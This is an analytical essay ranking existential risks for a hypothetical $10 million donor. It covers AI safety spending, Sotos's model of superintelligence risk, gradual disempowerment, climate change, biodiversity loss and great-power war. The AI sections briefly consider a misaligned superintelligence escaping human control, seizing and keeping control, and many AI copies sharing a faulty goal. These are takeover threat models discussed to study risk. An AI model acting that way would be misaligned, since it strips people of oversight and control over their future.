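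### Spending on safety and on development

The available figures for comparing the money on each side are rough and rather old. Thorstad mentions that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, received over $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite the 2024 AI Index, which put funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) at $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 amount. Investment in AI has grown enormously since then.

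The two figures also measure different things. The institute can spend its money over many years, and AI companies do safety research that isn't listed separately in either figure. Even if the institute had spent all its money in one year, it would have spent about $1 for every $42 that went into generative AI in 2023.

For the foundation with $10 million, the more useful question is how much its gift would add to safety work. If the world spends $600 million a year on AI safety and each doubling of that budget removes the same share of the original risk, the gift would increase the budget by a sixtieth, or about 2.4% of a doubling. To match the average benefit of $10 million spent on NASA's asteroid telescope, a doubling would have to remove only 1/760,000 of the AI risk Ord estimates, which is 1 in 10. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, a doubling would have to remove 1/7,600 of it. If the world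 already spent $6 billion a year, each of these shares would be ten times larger.

Spending on AI safety easily meets such low thresholds unless it does no good or makes things worse, which could happen. Research that makes AI systems more reliable also makes them easier to sell, so it might speed up development as well as making it safer. A donor can reduce this risk by funding work that companies have little commercial reason to pay for, such as independent tests of dangerous behaviour.

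### Sotos's case against giving superintelligence priority

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) argues that concern about superintelligence is at best secondary. An intelligence with no connection to the outside world can't hurt anyone, however clever or malevolent it is. To destroy civilisation, a superintelligence would have to act through something else, such as nuclear weapons or biotechnology. People already control these systems, and some might use them with the help of ordinary software. A superintelligence would therefore be one more member of the group that could already end civilisation.

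Sotos turns this into a model. Suppose that N people can each bring about the collapse of civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has the same small probability P of doing so in any year. Civilisation gets through a year only if none of them does it, which has a probability of (1 − P)^N. After y years the probability of survival is (1 − P)^(N × y). Setting that equal to one half gives the median time until collapse:

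median years until collapse = ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.693 ÷ (N × P)

Now add a superintelligence that is exactly as dangerous as one of these people. N becomes N + 1, and the median falls by

years lost ≈ 0.693 ÷ (P × N × (N + 1))

The loss shrinks roughly with the square of the number of people, because N appears twice in the denominator. In Sotos's example, 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing collapse. The median time until collapse is 231 years, and adding a superintelligence shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years and the loss is less than 7 hours.

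A superintelligence might be far more dangerous than one person. The model can allow for this by counting an entity with k times one person's probability of ending civilisation as k people. Sotos considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation, equivalent to 50,000 people, and argues that a world with 50,000 such people is both closer and more likely than software with the goal of killing everyone.

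That reply is a large concession, because with 3,000 people in the model, adding this superintelligence cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. The 28-day figure therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that a superintelligence is no more dangerous than one person with the right training.

The square law also depends on measuring the harm as years lost from the median. When more people can end civilisation, the median is shorter, so a newcomer has fewer years to take away. The danger that the newcomer adds in any one year hardly changes. Ord's measure, the probability of catastrophe over a century, gives a clearer picture:

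| | 3,000 people | 30,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over a century from people alone | 26% | 95% |
| Increase from a superintelligence as dangerous as one person | 0.007 points | 0.0005 points |
| Increase from a superintelligence with a 5% risk per year | 74 points | 5 points |

The last figure shows what Sotos calls a ceiling effect. If people are almost certain to destroy civilisation anyway, a superintelligence can't add much to the risk. The same effect also limits the gain from removing the threat from people. With 30,000 people and the more dangerous superintelligence, eliminating that threat would lower the risk over the century by only about half a point, because the superintelligence would probably end civilisation regardless. By the same reasoning, the people would be the unimportant threat. When two dangers are both large, each can make work on the other look like a poor use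 of resources, and the answer may be to work on both.

The ceiling matters only if the risk from people is already enormous, and Sotos has no measurements of that risk. He says one in a million is probably too low. He also tries an estimate of 180,000 people with relevant expertise, based on scientific publications from 2008 to 2015, which gives a median of 3.8 years until collapse. If that estimate had been right since 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of reaching 2026. Its survival suggests that far fewer people could cause a collapse, or that they are much less likely to try. Torres's research on who would want to kill everyone supports the same conclusion.

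Independence is another doubtful assumption. Millions of copies of one AI system could share the same faulty goal, and the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated with one another. A superintelligence could also change P for everyone else, by helping people cause a disaster or by helping the authorities stop them. Sotos defines collapse as a profound loss of technology, which people might recover from. A superintelligence trying to keep control would be less likely to allow a recovery.

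These criticisms weaken the title's claim more than they weaken the practical advice. Limits on who or what can use the most dangerous technologies would protect against misuse by people today and by a misaligned AI later. Sotos notes that even a brilliant plan may require physical things that take time to make, which would give people a chance to interfere. A funder who doubts that anyone can solve alignment could reasonably pay for such limits instead to reduce the risk from AI.

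### AI as a risk factor

AI can also make other threats worse, as Torres expected environmental decline to do. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen examine how existing systems could do this by affecting information and the balance of power between governments, companies and citizens.

They share Torres's worry about an AI arms race, and add that large technology companies may become hard for governments to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted the country's news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Surveillance gives governments more power over their own citizens. Facial recognition in a police station might contribute to an existential catastrophe, without being one itself, by helping to make a dictatorship permanent.

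Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present all this as a hypothesis. They trace plausible causes and effects without estimating their size, and they deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. AI could also help scientists detect outbreaks or governments coordinate their response to a disaster. Existing AI could therefore increase or reduce other risks overall.

The idea of accumulative risk takes this further by describing a catastrophe that builds up from many smaller harms, such as cyberattacks, unreliable information and weakened institutions, until society can no longer absorb a shock it would once have survived. Suppose a society can cope with two of its four essential systems failing during a crisis, but not three. If each system has an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance of collapse is 2.7%. If AI raises each system's chance of failing to 30%, the chance of collapse rises to 8.4%.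 Each failure is then one and a half times as likely but collapse is about three times as likely, so someone who assessed the four harms separately would miss most of the danger.

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and governments use it to make decisions because it is faster. Each change may be sensible, but a government that no longer depends on its citizens as workers, soldiers or taxpayers has less reason to care what they want. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that "we are handing over more and more power" to AI as it automates the economy and society.

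This possibility doesn't require AI systems to seek power, so Thorstad's objection doesn't apply. Sotos's model doesn't cover it either, since nobody uses a weapon. But a slow process gives people time to object, and voters could keep humans in charge of important decisions. The danger is greatest if people notice too late, or if every country fears falling behind the others. Nobody has good evidence about how likely that is. A loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent and bad enough to destroy most of humanity's potential.

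Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk had caused the surge of investment in AI, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. If existing AI is a risk factor, work against disinformation or intrusive surveillance might also reduce existential risk, though it may not be the best way to do so.

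### Why one line for AI is too few

The 1 in 10 estimate for AI in Ord's table covers only unaligned AI. As with great-power war, any effect AI has on other threats is included in the estimates for those threats, so AI's total contribution to existential risk could be higher or lower than 1 in 10.

Suppose that misaligned superintelligence carries a 5% risk over the century and that all other threats together carry an independent 6%, so the total is 10.7%. (These numbers are invented.) Solving alignment would remove 4.7 points. What stopping AI altogether would achieve depends on how AI has changed the other threats:

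| | AI has raised other risks from 4% to 6% | AI has lowered other risks from 8% to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction from solving alignment | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Reduction from having no AI | 6.7 points | 2.7 points |

Having no AI would be safer than aligning it if AI makes other threats worse, but less safe if AI helps against them. The amount of risk listed under "AI" therefore depends on which alternative the person ranking the risks has in mind. The same is true of climate change.

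Different projects also address different parts of the problem. Alignment research could prevent a superintelligence from taking over, but a perfectly obedient system would be very useful to a dictator and might speed up gradual disempowerment. Limits on surveillance would help against a dictator but do little about a system that escapes human control. The foundation can't use survey figures to decide how to divide its money between these projects, because the AI Impacts question combines extinction with disempowerment and doesn't cover how either would happen.

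So the foundation's second proposal could rank very differently depending on what kind of "AI safety" work it would fund. The foundation needs an estimate of the direct risk to rank work on misalignment, but for work on surveillance or disinformation it needs the same kind of evidence as for the climate proposal. That means estimating how much the problem adds to other risks and how much of the problem $10 million could remove.

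## Climate change and biodiversity loss: how much indirect risk they add

Published guesses at how much existential risk climate change adds by worsening other threats range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Even the highest is a hundredth of Ord's estimate of the risk from AI.

Climate change could contribute to an existential catastrophe in three ways. Heat, flooding or hunger could kill everyone. Warming could lead to a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Or it could raise the chance of another catastrophe, such as nuclear war. Someone can think the first is nearly impossible and still worry a good deal about the third.

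Ord's 2020 estimate of 1 in 1,000 is for climate change's own line in the table, and it includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Climate change* puts the chance that warming directly causes extinction below 1 in 1,000,000, and its contribution to other existential risks at something like 1 in 10,000. John Halstead wrote *Climate change and longtermism* (2022) as research for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He built several models of direct extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000. His best guess for the indirect risk is also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get that above 1 in 1,000.

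| | Direct risk | Risk through other threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 1,000 (existential catastrophe) | Spread over the other lines of his table |
| 80,000 Hours, earlier version | About 1 in 10,000 (implied) | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, later version | Below 1 in 1,000,000 (extinction) | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Halstead, 2022 | Below 1 in 100,000 (extinction) | About 1 in 100,000 |

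The earlier 80,000 Hours figures come from a quotation in *Climate change problem profile*, a discussion on the EA Forum. The indirect estimate fell tenfold between the two versions and the direct one about a hundredfold, which suggests that such numbers are not very reliable. Luke Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, calls Ord's use of a precise figure "largely baseless" and says that nobody knows whether ecological damage could spiral into human extinction. He says the same of every other suspected cause. His criticism is therefore a reason to distrust all the estimates in the table, but it doesn't support ranking climate change higher.

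### How hot it could get

Future warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and how strongly the climate responds. Scientists describe the response with a number called equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Doubling it would produce about 1.2°C on its own, but water vapour and clouds amplify the effect. Each further doubling adds roughly the same amount again:

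eventual warming ≈ sensitivity × log₂(carbon dioxide concentration ÷ 278)

The pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide is taken as 278 parts per million. At 700 parts per million, a climate sensitivity of 3°C would give 4.0°C of warming, and a sensitivity of 5°C would give 6.7°C.

Since *The Precipice* was published, the news on both emissions and climate sensitivity has been fairly good. When Ord wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, thought sensitivity was likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. That left about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher value, which accounted for much of the existential risk from climate change. The IPCC has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C and gives a 95% chance that sensitivity is below 5°C. Many of the direst predictions also assumed the highest of four standard emissions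 pathways, RCP8.5, but Ord now expects emissions to follow a path between the lowest two.

Ord distinguishes two kinds of improvement. People lowered the risk by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been, while research on climate sensitivity showed that the danger had always been smaller than scientists feared. Taking both into account, Halstead estimates that current policy will most likely lead to about 2.7°C of warming, with roughly a 5% chance of 4°C. He now puts the chance of 6°C, which once seemed to be above 10%, well below 1%.

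*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is less reassuring. Lower emissions don't guarantee lower concentrations, because thawing permafrost and a drying Amazon could release carbon, and one such change could set off another. The paper also gives an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. This is close to the 1 in 6 implied by the IPCC's old range, but hard to reconcile with the new one. The IPCC now gives at least a 66% chance that sensitivity is between 2.5°C and 4°C. If there were also an 18% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C, at most 16% would remain for everything below 2.5°C and between 4°C and 4.5°C.

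Kemp and colleagues' better argument is that scientists study the worst outcomes too little. Kemp mentions a survey in which over 60% of the IPCC authors who replied expected at least 3°C of warming by the end of the century, yet fewer than 10% of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports concern 3°C or more. Kemp and colleagues call the possibility of societal collapse or extinction "dangerously underexplored".

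An outcome that few people have studied could turn out milder or worse than expected, but uncertainty about warming raises the average damage if damage grows faster than temperature. Suppose damage rises with the cube of warming. Then 3°C of warming for certain does 27 units of damage, while an even chance of 2°C or 4°C does 36 on average. Research on very hot outcomes is cheap compared with preventing them, which matters to a funder with only $10 million.

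### Whether warming could kill everyone

Climate change could make the whole planet uninhabitable only through a runaway greenhouse effect. Halstead reports that in models, it takes at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide to produce one. Burning all the fossil fuels people could plausibly extract would lead to about 2,000, according to 80,000 Hours.

The most likely warming from burning all the fossil fuels is about 7°C. In one model, the low clouds that shade the oceans could break up at around 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, adding another 8°C. Many scientists think the model is too simple, but 80,000 Hours treats roughly 13°C as the worst case. At that level of warming, people in the tropics could not work outdoors for most of the year. One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted expected droughts and failed harvests to kill hundreds of millions. Even so, large parts of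 the Earth would stay cool enough to live in. If all the polar ice melted, the sea would rise by about 80 metres and flood fifty major cities, but most land would stay dry.

Kemp objects that showing people could still farm somewhere does not show that they would survive, since billions of them would have to reach that land and share it without destroying one another. He's right, but a war over the remaining farmland is an indirect risk, so his objection is mostly a reason to count the danger as indirect rather than direct.

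The geological record contains evidence for both sides. Kemp cites an analysis in which 5.2°C of warming would probably cause a mass extinction, and climate change played some part in all five of the great extinctions so far. Halstead answers that hot periods in the last 145 million years did not bring ecological disaster, even when the world was at least 17°C hotter than now. Even a mass extinction would not necessarily include humans, who farm, build shelters and live on every continent.

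### Collapse without recovery

80,000 Hours guesses that even in the worst 1% of scenarios, climate change is extremely unlikely to kill more than a billion people, and that the deaths would probably be spread over something like a century. That pace would give people time to adapt. Climate change seems less likely to cause civilisation to collapse than to make recovery harder after a collapse with some other cause.

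Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, one that stays dormant until conditions change. Survivors of a nuclear war would have to restart farming in a hotter and less predictable climate. They would also lack the fuels that powered the first industrial revolution if earlier generations had burned all the accessible coal and oil.

By making civilisation slightly less likely to recover from a collapse, climate change could add as much existential risk as Ord's whole estimate for climate change. Suppose there is a 5% chance that war or disease causes a global collapse this century, and that civilisation would have a 90% chance of recovering in today's climate but an 88% chance in a hotter one. The hotter climate would then add 0.1 percentage points of existential risk, or 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good evidence about how likely recovery would be in either climate.

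Attempts to cool the planet could create another latent risk. Aircraft could spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, but they would have to keep spraying to maintain the cooling. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights, warming that would otherwise have taken decades would happen within years.

Kemp tells a speculative story to show how an extinction might have many causes. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C. A hurricane hits New York, and NATO begins spraying particles to cool the planet. International tension grows until a nuclear war breaks out and stops the spraying. The survivors then face rapid warming, depleted fisheries, new diseases and an altered smallpox virus from an abandoned laboratory.

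Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, replies that stories like this each require many unlikely events. A story with six steps, each 20% likely given the ones before, has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of coming true. But there may be thousands of such stories, as Hilton concedes, so their combined probability could be much higher than that of any one. He also thinks that a large catastrophe would fall far short of an existential one.

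### From bad weather to war

People who call climate change a "threat multiplier" usually have in mind a chain of events in which bad weather ruins harvests, food prices rise, people leave their homes, and fighting breaks out where they go or among those who stay.

There is good evidence for the first step in the chain, from warming to crop losses. Kemp and colleagues report that in the four most important maize-growing regions, the chance of production losses above 10% rises from 7% a year at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. But Halstead cites projections in which long-run average food consumption per head is higher than today even at 4°C, because farming keeps improving. Both could happen, since a world with plenty of food in most years can still have severe shortages in others, especially if frightened governments ban exports.

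How many people migrate depends heavily on what governments do. A half-metre rise in sea level would displace 72 million people without sea defences but fewer than half a million with them. Heat is harder to protect people from. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, and Kemp and colleagues show that that number could reach 2 billion by 2070 on a fairly high emissions path, many of them in countries that are already unstable.

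Syria is the best-known example of the full chain from climate change to unrest. In *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent*, Colin Kelley and colleagues (2015) examined the drought of 2007–10, the region's worst since measurements began. Crops failed, farming families moved to the cities in large numbers, and an uprising began in 2011. Using climate models and a century of rainfall, temperature and air pressure records, the researchers found that human influence on the climate had made a three-year drought that severe two to three times more likely. They concluded that the drought had a "catalytic effect" on unrest in a country that already suffered from poor governance and bad farming policies.

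The calculation covers only the drought, though. If warming doubled or tripled the chance of such a drought, it accounts for between half and two thirds of that chance. Its share of the chance of war is roughly that fraction multiplied by the drought's share. Warming was therefore responsible for 5–7% of the chance of war if the drought was responsible for a tenth of it, and 25–33% if the drought was responsible for half. A single case can't show which estimate is closer, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2011 without the drought. Bad policy might have driven many of the families off their land anyway, and people in the cities had other reasons to rise up.

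*Did climate change help spark the Syrian war?* (2015), a Columbia University press article, includes an outside researcher's view that the study it covers is consistent with a large body of statistical evidence linking climate to conflict. But Halstead reports that scholars of civil war agree that climate has so far mattered much less than poverty and weak government, though they disagree strongly about the future. Kemp adds that nobody knows whether the relationship would change at higher temperatures.

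Kemp's account of the Maya city of Caracol helps explain why results vary so much. The city went through two similar droughts. It survived one with few signs of trouble but fell into a lasting crisis during the other, when war and inequality had already divided it. Caracol is only one city, but its history fits modern research, which finds the strongest effects in places with weak governments and ethnic divisions.

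### Why local wars are a poor guide to great-power wars

Nearly all of this research concerns civil conflict, which the studies often define as fighting between a government and its citizens that kills more than 25 people. A war between nuclear powers could kill a hundred million times as many. Wars between states have been too rare since 1945 to support the same kind of statistics.

Halstead thinks farming is the most likely link between climate change and war between countries. Poor harvests cause civil conflict, and there is some evidence that countries with civil conflict get into more military disputes with their neighbours. That could matter for India and Pakistan, and 80,000 Hours mentions a possible struggle over water in Kashmir. It's much harder to see how poor harvests would push the United States into war with China or Russia. Kemp and colleagues suggest that great powers might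 fight over attempts to cool the planet, or over who may keep emitting carbon, but we can't estimate the odds of either from a study of drought in Syria.

So the evidence on civil wars can't simply be scaled up. But we can work out what share of the risk from great-power war each indirect estimate would attribute to climate change. On Ord's figures, great-power war accounts for a tenth of a total risk of 1 in 6, or about 1 in 60. If climate change added 1 in 10,000 entirely through great-power war, it would be responsible for only 0.6% of that risk. Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would make it responsible for 0.06%. Someone who accepted Ord's figure for great-power war and thought climate change was responsible for 5% of it would put the indirect risk at 1 in 1,200.

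Hilton, however, puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at 1 in 1,000. A 1 in 10,000 risk from climate change is about 9% of that total, which is not small by comparison. A low number for climate change may therefore mean that the estimator thinks climate change rarely causes wars, or that wars rarely end civilisation. A funder who ranks risks using Ord's number for AI and Hilton's number for climate change may make climate change look less important than either of them believes.

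### Feedback between disasters

A simple chain also doesn't show how later events can worsen the problems that caused them. For example, hungry people riot, the riots stop farmers from planting, and the next harvest is even smaller. Researchers draw these relationships as causal loop diagrams, where arrows connect the factors and a sign on each arrow shows whether an increase in one factor raises or lowers the next. Reinforcing loops amplify an initial change, and balancing loops counteract it.

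Catherine Richards and colleagues used 41 studies to draw a diagram linking climate change, food insecurity and the collapse of societies, measuring collapse by deaths, conflict and emigration. The diagram shows which links researchers have found evidence for. Kemp considers this perhaps the best study so far of how climate risks spread, but it leaves out other kinds of ecological damage.

A diagram like this can't produce a probability unless someone also measures how strong the arrows are. Suppose drought cuts a country's harvest by 10%, and each loss, by causing unrest, leads to a further loss g times as large. The losses add up to

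10% × (1 + g + g² + …) = 10% ÷ (1 − g)

Suppose a country suffers an initial loss of 10%, and each loss causes a further loss g times as large. If g is 0.5, the total loss is 20%. If g is 0.8, it is 50%, and if g reaches 1, the losses keep growing until something else stops them. Food imports can act as a balancing loop. If they make up for 0.3 of each loss, the total with g at 0.8 falls from 50% to 20%. A diagram of the feedback loop would look the same whether g was 0.5 or 0.8, even though the difference is between a bad year and a famine.

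This gives some support to Torres's worry about thresholds, but it also means that paying for imports or food reserves might help more than preventing some of the drought.

### Biodiversity loss

Biodiversity loss is partly separate from climate change, though the two are often treated as one problem. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) gives each its own chapter, while describing global risks as interconnected. Warming destroys habitats, but so do farming, fishing and pollution, so species would keep disappearing even if the world stopped emitting carbon tomorrow.

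Torres's strongest claim about biodiversity was that the global ecosystem might collapse suddenly and irreversibly. Scientists have seen individual ecosystems do this, as when a coral reef quickly turns into a bed of algae and stays that way. Kemp cites early findings that one such shift can trigger others, and that larger and more complex ecosystems may collapse faster and more completely. In the most pessimistic models, climate change alone commits up to 40% of species to extinction by mid-century.

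The collapse of a reef doesn't show that the whole biosphere could collapse. The plants and animals on a reef share water, whereas a forest in Congo and a grassland in Kazakhstan have little direct contact. Suppose the world depends on ten regions, each with a 10% chance of ecological collapse this century. If the collapses are independent, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 10 billion. If a common cause would bring down either all of them or none, the chance is 1 in 10. The case for a global tipping point therefore depends on how closely ecosystems are connected, or on whether something like extreme warming would hit them all at once.

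Losing many species would not necessarily starve people, because they get most of their food from a few crops and farm animals. Losing every pollinator would cut agricultural production by only about 10%, according to models that 80,000 Hours cites. 80,000 Hours also reports that Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, who studied the question in more detail, concluded that ecosystem collapse is extremely unlikely to threaten human existence. Halstead reaches much the same conclusion about the danger to farming.

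Researchers have studied fewer ways that biodiversity loss could indirectly lead to catastrophe than they have for climate change. Changes in where animals live could expose people to new diseases, and depleted fisheries would leave survivors of another disaster with less to eat. The closest estimate in Ord's table is 1 in 1,000 for environmental damage other than climate change, which covers more than biodiversity loss. Torres may have been right to call both problems context risks, but the evidence doesn't support ranking them equally.

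### Whether a list of threats is the wrong tool

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that estimates like these start from a mistake, because the field looks for single hazards that could kill everyone and so ends up favouring speculative ones. Scientists know enough about the effects of a warmer climate to rule out many ways it might cause extinction, but they know much less about superintelligence and can rule out very little.

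Cremer and Kemp would separate a hazard from people's vulnerability to it, and would also assess how many people are exposed and how they respond. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that destroys a region's power supply shortly before a heatwave. An entry for "heatwaves" in a list of threats would not show that fixing the power lines quickly was the best way to help.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat*, SJ Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk makes the related complaint that many assessments add up the effects that are easiest to measure, such as heat deaths and lost crops, and conclude that humanity would survive. Beard would rather start by asking what could destabilise a global civilisation, and then ask whether climate change could cause that.

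These are good reasons to distrust a short list of hazards with one number beside each. But a foundation still has to divide its $10 million, and any division implies a comparison of the options, even if the foundation never states it. Cremer and Kemp accept this and want people to keep studying hazards, but they ask for a way to set priorities that relies more on evidence and that others can replicate.

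They propose asking how much a given process raises the overall likelihood of extinction, in a world with particular weaknesses and strengths. This is very close to Ord's measure of contribution to total risk, but focuses more narrowly on extinction. It improves on common practice by letting a funder rank projects by how much each would lower the total risk, instead of ranking "climate change" against "AI". These projects could include protecting power grids or helping rival governments talk during a crisis. Halstead warns that this approach may not favour climate work, because AI, engineered diseases and nuclear weapons also have indirect effects, and he expects the largest direct threats to have the largest indirect effects.

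### What the next dollar would do

Climate change gets far more money than any other danger discussed so far. 80,000 Hours estimates that over $640 billion a year is spent on it, including $5–10 billion from philanthropists. In the same comparison, work to prevent catastrophic pandemics received about $1 billion. The figures date from around 2020 to 2022, but the gap is so wide that newer ones are unlikely to reverse it.

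Halstead would still like governments and companies to spend more on climate change. He thinks the world treats other catastrophic risks roughly as it would treat climate change if only a few hundred people took it seriously and society spent a million dollars a year on it.

80,000 Hours says that a well-chosen $10 donation could cut emissions by more than a person would by halving their own carbon footprint, which saves 2–10 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At $1 a tonne, the foundation's $10 million could prevent roughly 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Burning 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would cause about 7°C of warming. If warming is proportional to emissions, the gift would therefore prevent very roughly 0.000006°C, or two millionths of the 2.7°C that Halstead expects.

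Suppose climate change contributes 1 in 1,000 to total existential risk, the top of the range for indirect estimates, and that this contribution is proportional to warming. The gift would then lower existential risk by about 1 in 420 million. If the risk instead rises with the cube of warming, the reduction would be three times as large. If climate change contributes only 1 in 10,000, the reduction would be a tenth as large.

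A calculation from budgets gives a similar answer. An extra $10 million increases spending of $640 billion by one part in 64,000. If doubling that spending would remove a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 risk, the extra $10 million lowers existential risk by about 1 in 440 million. The tenth is a guess, so the close match is partly luck.

Either way, the result is a little worse than the average for NASA's asteroid telescope, which was 1 in 320 million on Ord's figures. To get the same result through AI safety, the foundation would have to remove about one 42-millionth of the risk that Ord assigns to AI.

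These figures are for cutting emissions, which may not be the best climate project for reducing existential risk. 80,000 Hours notes that few researchers study how climate change interacts with other catastrophic risks. If $10 million of this research led governments to reduce climate change's contribution by one part in 10,000, it would lower existential risk by 1 in 10 million, about 40 times as much as the emissions cuts.

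A funder who cares mainly about people alive today has a stronger reason to cut emissions. Kemp cites an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels caused about 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. Cleaner energy would prevent many such deaths even if it never prevented a war.

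## Great-power war: a pathway-by-pathway estimate

Ord guesses that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of all existential risk, which is about 1.7 percentage points, or 1 in 60. That is about 17,000 times his estimate for asteroids and comets. The four natural risks in his table total roughly 1 in 5,000, about an eightieth of the risk from war. Even if he overestimated the risk from war tenfold, it would still be greater than the four natural risks combined.

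He argues for the figure only briefly, on the grounds that the threat of great-power war lay behind most of the existential risk of the twentieth century. He doesn't divide the tenth among nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI, so nobody can check the parts.

Clare (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, estimated the parts separately. Stephen Clare did most of this work at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. He had no academic background in international relations, but he spoke to about 20 experts. He counts the United States, China, India and Russia as great powers, and gives these estimates for the period from 2022 to 2100:

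| Event | Clare's estimate |
|---|---|
| Serious, direct conflict between great powers | About 35% |
| War deadlier than the Second World War | About 10% |
| Extinction-level war | 0.1–1% |
| Existential disaster due to great-power war | 1–2% |

Clare points out that the last figure is close to Ord's. The agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because Clare knew Ord's number when he chose his own.

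### Weapons that nobody has invented

Clare describes three routes from great-power rivalry to catastrophe. Tension can make other dangers worse even without a war. A war can directly cause a catastrophe, or humanity can survive the war but come out of it weaker or under a worse government.

More than 99% of the risk in Clare's model comes from future military technology. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and the two world wars hardly show on a graph of world population. He concludes that a war would need very different weapons or tactics to threaten everyone. He can't say what the weapons would be, and compares himself to a researcher in the 1930s who was horrified by mustard gas but couldn't foresee the atomic bomb.

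He estimates this risk by multiplying three conditional probabilities, once for a century with a great-power war and once for a century without. The table shows his ranges next to example values chosen from within them:

| Step | Range without war | Example | Range with war | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents powerful new weapons | Over 50% | 60% | Over 50% | 60% |
| Someone uses them, on purpose or by accident | 5–30% | 15% | 30–70% | 50% |
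| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 5% | 0.5–25% | 10% |
| All three happen | | 0.45% | | 3% |

With a 35% chance of war, the total risk in the example is 0.35 × 3% + 0.65 × 0.45%, or about 1.3%. If war were impossible, a risk of 0.45% would remain, because weapons can also cause disasters in peacetime. War therefore contributes about 0.9 percentage points. If Clare's 1–2% includes both chains, as his description suggests, it overstates how much preventing war would reduce the risk.

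The result depends mostly on the last step, the chance that an unknown weapon would destroy civilisation, and nobody has evidence about that. With the chance of invention still at 60%, Clare's lowest values for a century with a war give a risk of 0.09%, and his highest give 10.5%. Most of that gap comes from the last step. The chance of war matters less. Raising it from 35% to 45% increases the total in the example from 1.3% to 1.6%.

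### Why the other pathways look small

If future technology accounts for more than 99% of a risk that is at most 2%, the other pathways in the model add up to less than 1 in 5,000. Ord estimates the risk from nuclear war alone at 1 in 1,000. Clare thinks that nuclear powers would be reluctant to use their weapons, and that even a large exchange between the United States and Russia would have perhaps a 5% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter.

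A war might also let a dictatorship take over the world. Clare gives this a 1% chance if a war happens, and a 1% chance that such a takeover would be permanent enough to count as an existential catastrophe, for a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. The risk is tiny, but it complicates efforts to promote peace. A country that cuts its forces to calm a rival may make war less likely, but it also gives the rival a better chance of winning if war comes anyway. Clare gives the example of Britain and the United States before the Second World War, when rearming may have been right even if it made war more likely.

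The remaining pathway is closest to Torres's claim that a damaged world would cope badly with the next threat. If a great-power war happens, Clare puts the chance that a second disaster destroys the weakened world at about 1 in 10,000. With a 35% chance of war, the overall chance is about 1 in 29,000.

He relies here on calculations by Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction. Suppose a war killed 99.99% of humanity and left 800,000 survivors in 80 separate groups. If each group had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would is 0.9 to the power of 80, or about 1 in 4,600. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which they would not be if years of failed harvests hit all 80 at once.

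Rodriguez's calculation also covers only extinction that follows fairly directly from the collapse. Survivors might rebuild under permanently bad governments, or develop dangerous technology before they had restored the institutions to control it. Clare had assumed that the most dangerous technologies would not be invented while civilisation was recovering, but he agreed this was doubtful when a reader questioned it. So his estimate of 1 in 10,000 is probably too low. If the true figure were 1 in 100, this pathway would add 0.35 percentage points of existential risk and would no longer be negligible.

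### Tension without war

International tension is the part of Clare's scheme closest to a context risk, because it can last for decades and affects how countries deal with nearly every other danger. Clare left it out of his model because he was too uncertain about how large its effect is, and even about whether it raises or lowers existential risk overall.

Great-power tension has often done harm. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a later article by Clare, describes how the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but kept developing them for decades, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. In 2022, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States because of a dispute over Taiwan.

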